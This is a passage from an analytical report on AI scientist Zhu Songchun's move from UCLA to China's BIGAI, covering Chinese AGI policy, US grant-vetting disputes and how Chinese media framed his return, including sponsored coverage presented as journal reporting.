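The translations also differ in another sentence. In ChinaTalk's version, Zhu says that the first country to achieve a "generally intelligent entity" will hold the "ace in the hole" of technological competition. In Ernst's column this is a "winning hand", while in the House letter China becomes "the winner" through "truly universal intelligence". These are probably three translations of one Chinese sentence, with "universal" used for 通用, the word for "general" in BIGAI's name. The House version makes victory sound more certain than the other two.

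Zhu was asking for money and national attention at the time. ChatGPT had recently appeared, and he warned that China's gap with the United States might widen. Scientists who want a large programme have good reason to compare it to their country's most famous one. The remark is good evidence of how he wanted Chinese leaders to see AGI in 2023, but much weaker evidence of his intentions at UCLA, which he had left more than two years earlier.

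### State strategy and open research

BIGAI's place in Chinese policy is separate from Zhu's conduct as an American grant holder. Matthew Johnson argued for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025 that AGI had gone from a distant hope to an explicit goal of the Chinese state, and that BIGAI was an early step in that change. In his account, the Communist Party coordinates ministries, laboratories and companies to achieve research breakthroughs and spread AI across the economy. Success would also let the party shape how the most capable systems behave and which ones China exports.

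This fits BIGAI well, given its official backers and Zhu's own appeals to the state. Johnson's wider argument is weaker because it depends on the word 通用. He counts a contest for business applications in Inner Mongolia and an industry ministry plan for "general large models" as steps towards AGI, though both could easily be about general-purpose AI. He also finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping, though he acknowledges that the speech does not use the term. Chinese officials clearly want more capable AI, but fewer of them may share Zhu's particular goal than Johnson suggests.

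If BIGAI serves a rival state's strategy, American funding may have contributed more by training people than by producing research. Fundamental research is public, so China could have read Zhu's papers wherever he worked. Ernst is dismissive of the research itself and suggests that its most tangible product may have been a robot that folds laundry. Trained people are harder to replace. Ernst says six of the seven investigators on a 2020 robotics study with DARPA and Navy funding later went to BIGAI, and the Washington Times, citing CSET, reports that many of the institute's recruits came from Zhu's team at UCLA. Stoff concludes that American taxpayers trained "multiple generations" of scientists for institutions that support China's military and police.

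The first argument for keeping research open is that the United States benefits from it. The Daily Northwestern's *China Initiative* (2025) reports that, within the most-cited 1 per cent of research, the share of international work from the United States that involved Chinese scientists rose from about 11 per cent in 2008–2010 to more than 33 per cent in 2018–2020. This suggests that a general break would harm American research, though it does not show how good the work would have been without those scientists. Stoff himself accepts that open science served democracies well for at least half a century after the Second World War, but he thinks the balance changed when a leading scientific partner also became the main strategic rival.

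Enforcement also has drawbacks. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and technology theft, and it later had to drop a disclosure case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. The NSF suspended 24 grants and ended 16 others after investigating foreign affiliations between 2019 and October 2023, according to AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn*. Suspending or ending a grant lets an agency act on an undeclared affiliation without a criminal trial or a ban on working with China.

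CSET's study of BIGAI also does not call for cutting ties with China. It urges governments to follow Chinese AI more closely through open sources, as a basis for "practical engagement". In CSET's *Pentagon Faces Questions for Funding Top Chinese AI Scientist*, William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, says China takes what it needs from abroad to fill gaps in its own research. He adds that "we don't embargo basic science in any field", describing this openness as a weakness as well as defending it as a principle.

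Better disclosure, the obvious compromise, works only if someone checks the forms. FAI's *Why Is US Funding Research to Help China Win* (2024) used the Zhu inquiry to argue that federal vetting was broken. Two years later, a federal watchdog found that the Pentagon had two people to vet 27,000 research awards, as C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports. The Pentagon now plans to screen researchers with AI. Critics told C4ISRNET that AI may confuse the timing and nature of research partnerships, which are the details in dispute over Zhu's 2021 grants.

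## How Chinese media and institutions presented the return

The first press report of Zhu's move, published by the South China Morning Post in September 2020, presented it as part of a national effort. The newspaper wrote that he had returned "as Beijing strives to become a global leader in the field", and it made the same link directly under its headline. The reporting was independent but thin, since the news and Zhu's reasons came from the university's statement and the newspaper added the connection to Beijing's ambitions.

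Peking University reposted the article on its English site within days and left that opening unchanged, so it presumably did not mind the connection. It also kept a paragraph that names DARPA as the funder of a 2019 paper from Zhu's team, on robots that explain their actions so that people can trust them. The university was apparently still willing to publicise American defence funding in 2020.

The South China Morning Post still regularly covers scientists who move to China. Its *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of a plant identification app. Such a list cannot show how many scientists moved the other way.

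### Training talent for the nation

In 2021 Peking University also presented the return as a way to keep the next generation of researchers in China. An English article the university published that June opens with a speech by Xi Jinping, who wanted students' development to follow the "urgent needs of our country". Zhu then says that more good students will stay in China if "world-level experts of AI are around them".

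The Chinese feature that Peking University published a few weeks earlier goes further. In it, Zhu says that setting up the Tong Class puts into practice the spirit of a speech Xi gave at Tsinghua on 19 April 2021. The class may well serve the policy, but the speech cannot have been the reason for it, because Peking University had picked its first students in January and Zhu had presented the Tsinghua class five days before Xi's visit. This is a good reason to be careful with the patriotic explanations in such texts, including those for Zhu's return.

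### The "strategic scientist"

In its 2026 brochure, BIGAI says Zhu returned in 2020 as an "AI strategic scientist" (人工智能战略科学家). The university did not use this title in its 2021 features, where it called him a leading expert in computer vision and AI and an applied mathematician. BIGAI is therefore probably applying a later title to his 2020 return.

The label "strategic scientist" comes from official talent policy. The brochure also lists the kinds of people China wants to train as its "national strategic talent". Strategic scientists come second, after "masters" and ahead of leading researchers, young scientists, engineers and skilled workers. The title suggests someone who does research and also directs large programmes to meet national needs. This matches the brochure's account of how BIGAI works, under the heading "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), a term for mobilising many institutions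 behind a state goal. But the brochure does not name anyone who gave Zhu the title, so it may be a description rather than an appointment.

Zhu's honours are firmer evidence of official approval, because named bodies awarded them. In 2024 a national museum of scientists included him in a section on patriotic devotion in an exhibition called "Backbone of the Republic". In 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, named him a National Model Worker.

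Zhu is also a member of the 14th National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the political advisory body to which he made his "two bombs, one satellite" proposal. Members bring such proposals to the conference's annual meeting, held alongside the national legislature's. ChinaTalk covered Zhu's proposal in a round-up with several other AI proposals, including one for a Chinese counterpart to the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership. The seat gives him a platform and probably a hearing, but his proposals are not government policy.

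### A struggle over narrative

Economic View, an online financial outlet, published an interview with Zhu by Yuan Yuan on 12 January 2025, which CSET later translated. The outlet belongs to China News Service, a state press agency whose audience includes foreigners with ties to China and the Chinese diaspora, which Zhu was part of before his 2020 move.

Zhu argued that the AI race is "a struggle for global confidence and for control of the narrative". According to him, the dominant American account is that general AI depends on huge amounts of data, computing power and advanced chips, which other countries cannot match. In his view, people and companies elsewhere believe this, lose confidence and invest cautiously, while international capital goes to the United States and pays for the next round of research there. The gap then widens, which makes the account seem correct.

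His remedy was "independence of thought" (思想自主), meaning that China should develop its own theory of AI and its own measures of success. He said many Chinese companies had done the opposite in the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, rushing out imitations to win market share and wasting resources without any real breakthrough. He also blamed Chinese social media accounts for exaggerating America's lead, and called for changes to the way China evaluates and rewards research.

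The mechanism is plausible because investors act on their beliefs about the future. But a discouraging account can still be true, and if advanced chips really are a bottleneck, confidence will not remove it. Zhu also counts China's "massive data resources" among its advantages, which is odd given his own idea of "small data, big task". He has a stake in the answer, because if data and computing power decide the race, BIGAI chose the wrong method. Yuan quotes nobody who disagrees with Zhu.

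### The feature in Science

In March 2025 the American journal Science carried "AI gets a mind of its own", an article about Tong Tong. BIGAI reproduces the article in Chinese and English on the same page and presents it as Science reporting a breakthrough by a Chinese team. But the note that BIGAI and Peking University "supported" the article appears only after the Chinese text.

Readers can't tell from the word "supported" who wrote the article or how much anyone paid, but it would usually mean sponsored content, and the article reads like it. Zhu is the only person it quotes. It mentions Stuart Russell only for asking a question that Zhu answers, and David Mumford, Zhu's former supervisor, only for giving Zhu a trophy for perseverance.

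The article opens with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had just caused a stir because it cost so little to train, and calls this a welcome development for Zhu. That is only half right, because DeepSeek's success supported his complaint that people overrated the American lead in computing power, but its chatbot is a large language model, the kind of system that Zhu says cannot lead to AGI.

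Some readers missed that the article was sponsored. *DeepSeek Creates Tong Tong*, a post by apicciano on a City University of New York blog, described it as a featured article in Science and credited BIGAI's agent to DeepSeek in the headline. BIGAI's brochure still lists the article as a special report by the journal, along with a second one from September 2025 on simulated societies, which the university has republished as *Civilization in the making*. The list does not mention sponsorship for either article, so readers may assume that Science had assessed BIGAI's claims.

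### Coverage in 2026

Zhu had sharpened his argument about narrative by the summer of 2026. On 19 July he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a large Chinese industry event that he had last attended in 2019. The Intellectual (知识分子), a Chinese science outlet, published the speech under his name, with an editor's note that called his views far-sighted. In it he describes the AI boom as a "trio" played by Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. He argues that even if the bubble bursts, the United States will keep the data centres, power grids and talent that investors paid for, much as it kept the fibre-optic networks from the dot-com boom.

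He also says that the recent turmoil in technology shares confirmed the doubts about big data and large models that he had voiced in January 2025. The turmoil does not confirm them by itself, because falling prices suggest that investors paid too much, not whether large models can lead to AGI. Zhu seems to know this, because he told another interviewer that week that share prices alone are a poor guide to a bubble.

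Xiaojing (晓静, 2026), who interviewed Zhu for Tencent Tech, the technology news service of the internet company Tencent, wrote the most sceptical of the Chinese accounts, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* ("China's AI industry should not let 'Musk faith' lead it astray"). Xiaojing repeats much of Zhu's case and says that events are partly bearing him out, but also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still putting more into large models, and that leading Chinese companies saw these models as the most efficient tool available. Xiaojing adds that both camps have interests to protect, and asks whether Zhu's approach is far-sighted or an unverified academic bet, given that Tong Tong has not become a working business.

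Tencent has its own large models, so it is not a neutral source. Its article is also not sceptical throughout. It repeats the claim that Science "reported" on Zhu's work and leaves out the sponsorship. Still, it is much more careful than *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary published two months earlier in the business outlet Caixin. The commentary uses Zhu's phrase about giving machines a "heart" and says leading researchers and companies are "quietly abandoning" the idea that bigger models are the way forward. Tencent's account of what the companies were doing suggests the opposite.

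Descriptions of Tong Tong's mental age vary with the type of publication. Zhu's article in China Science Daily, *朱松纯：科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩* (2026) ("Deep integration of technology and the humanities"), states that the agent has reached the intelligence of a five- or six-year-old. Xiaojing writes that some of its abilities have reached that level by the team's own measure.

Zhu was in contention for the Marr Prize three times and won it once, but this record has become exaggerated as it passed from one outlet to another. In 2021 the university described it with an ambiguous idiom. IT之家's *北京通用人工智能研究院院长朱松纯：AI行业少不了文科生* (2026) ("The AI industry needs humanities students"), a technology site's summary of an interview on state television, says that he won the prize three times.

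In November 2026, Wang (王, 2026) reported for National Business Daily, in *朱松纯联手海光四代架构负责人创业，通芯智能获数亿元融资，主打原生AGI芯片架构*, that a chip company initiated by Zhu had raised hundreds of millions of yuan. BIGAI, the state-backed non-profit that Zhu directs, was one of the investors. This may be normal for an institute whose task includes bringing research to market, and BIGAI's brochure openly promotes several such companies. But the overlap raises the question of who approved the investment, which Wang does not address in the short report, which stays close to the company's announcement.

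### The missing inquiry

Newsweek published its investigation in November 2023, and the House inquiry began two months later. None of the six later texts mentions either. They differ in how much they say about Zhu's American career.

| Date | Text | Kind | His American career |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Economic View | State media interview | Not mentioned |
| March 2025 | Science feature, on BIGAI's site | Supported content | Harvard doctorate; led two research programmes at UCLA |
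| 2026 | BIGAI's brochure | Institute publicity | 28 years in the US; twice led joint US-British research projects |
| July 2026 | IT之家 | News site relaying state television | Only that he returned in 2020 |
| October 2026 | People's Daily | Essay by Zhu in the party newspaper | 28 years in the US |
| November 2026 | Wang | Business news | Not mentioned |

American research projects still appear as credentials, but neither the feature nor the brochure names the agencies that funded them, whereas the university's 2020 repost named DARPA. The omission may be deliberate, or it may be chance, since the texts are few and of different kinds.

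The omission of the congressional inquiry into Zhu's grants is easiest to understand in the brochure, which invites young researchers from China and abroad to join BIGAI. Some of them may work in American laboratories, and news of the inquiry would probably discourage them. The omission is more surprising in the interview with Economic View, where the inquiry could have been cited as an example of American hostility. Six texts are too few to show that no Chinese outlet covered the story, and there is no sign that anyone was told to avoid it.

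The People's Daily essay comes closest to a personal account. Zhu writes that he grew up in the Chinese countryside under the influence of Confucian ethics, then spent 28 years in the United States. He came to feel that Chinese people were proud of their civilisation as a whole but dismissive of many of its ideas, because nobody had given those ideas a mathematical form. He presents his work since 2020 as an attempt to give them one, and calls competition in AGI "in the end" a competition between cultures. China Military Online, the armed forces' news site, reposted the essay, but the essay is about a philosophy book, so the repost is not evidence of military research.

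This account presents the return as part of an intellectual project that began in America, and it may well be sincere. It leaves out the practical side of leaving, such as his grants, companies and laboratory in Los Angeles. None of the six texts gives Zhu's answer to the main American question, which is whether he declared his Chinese posts to the agencies that funded him.
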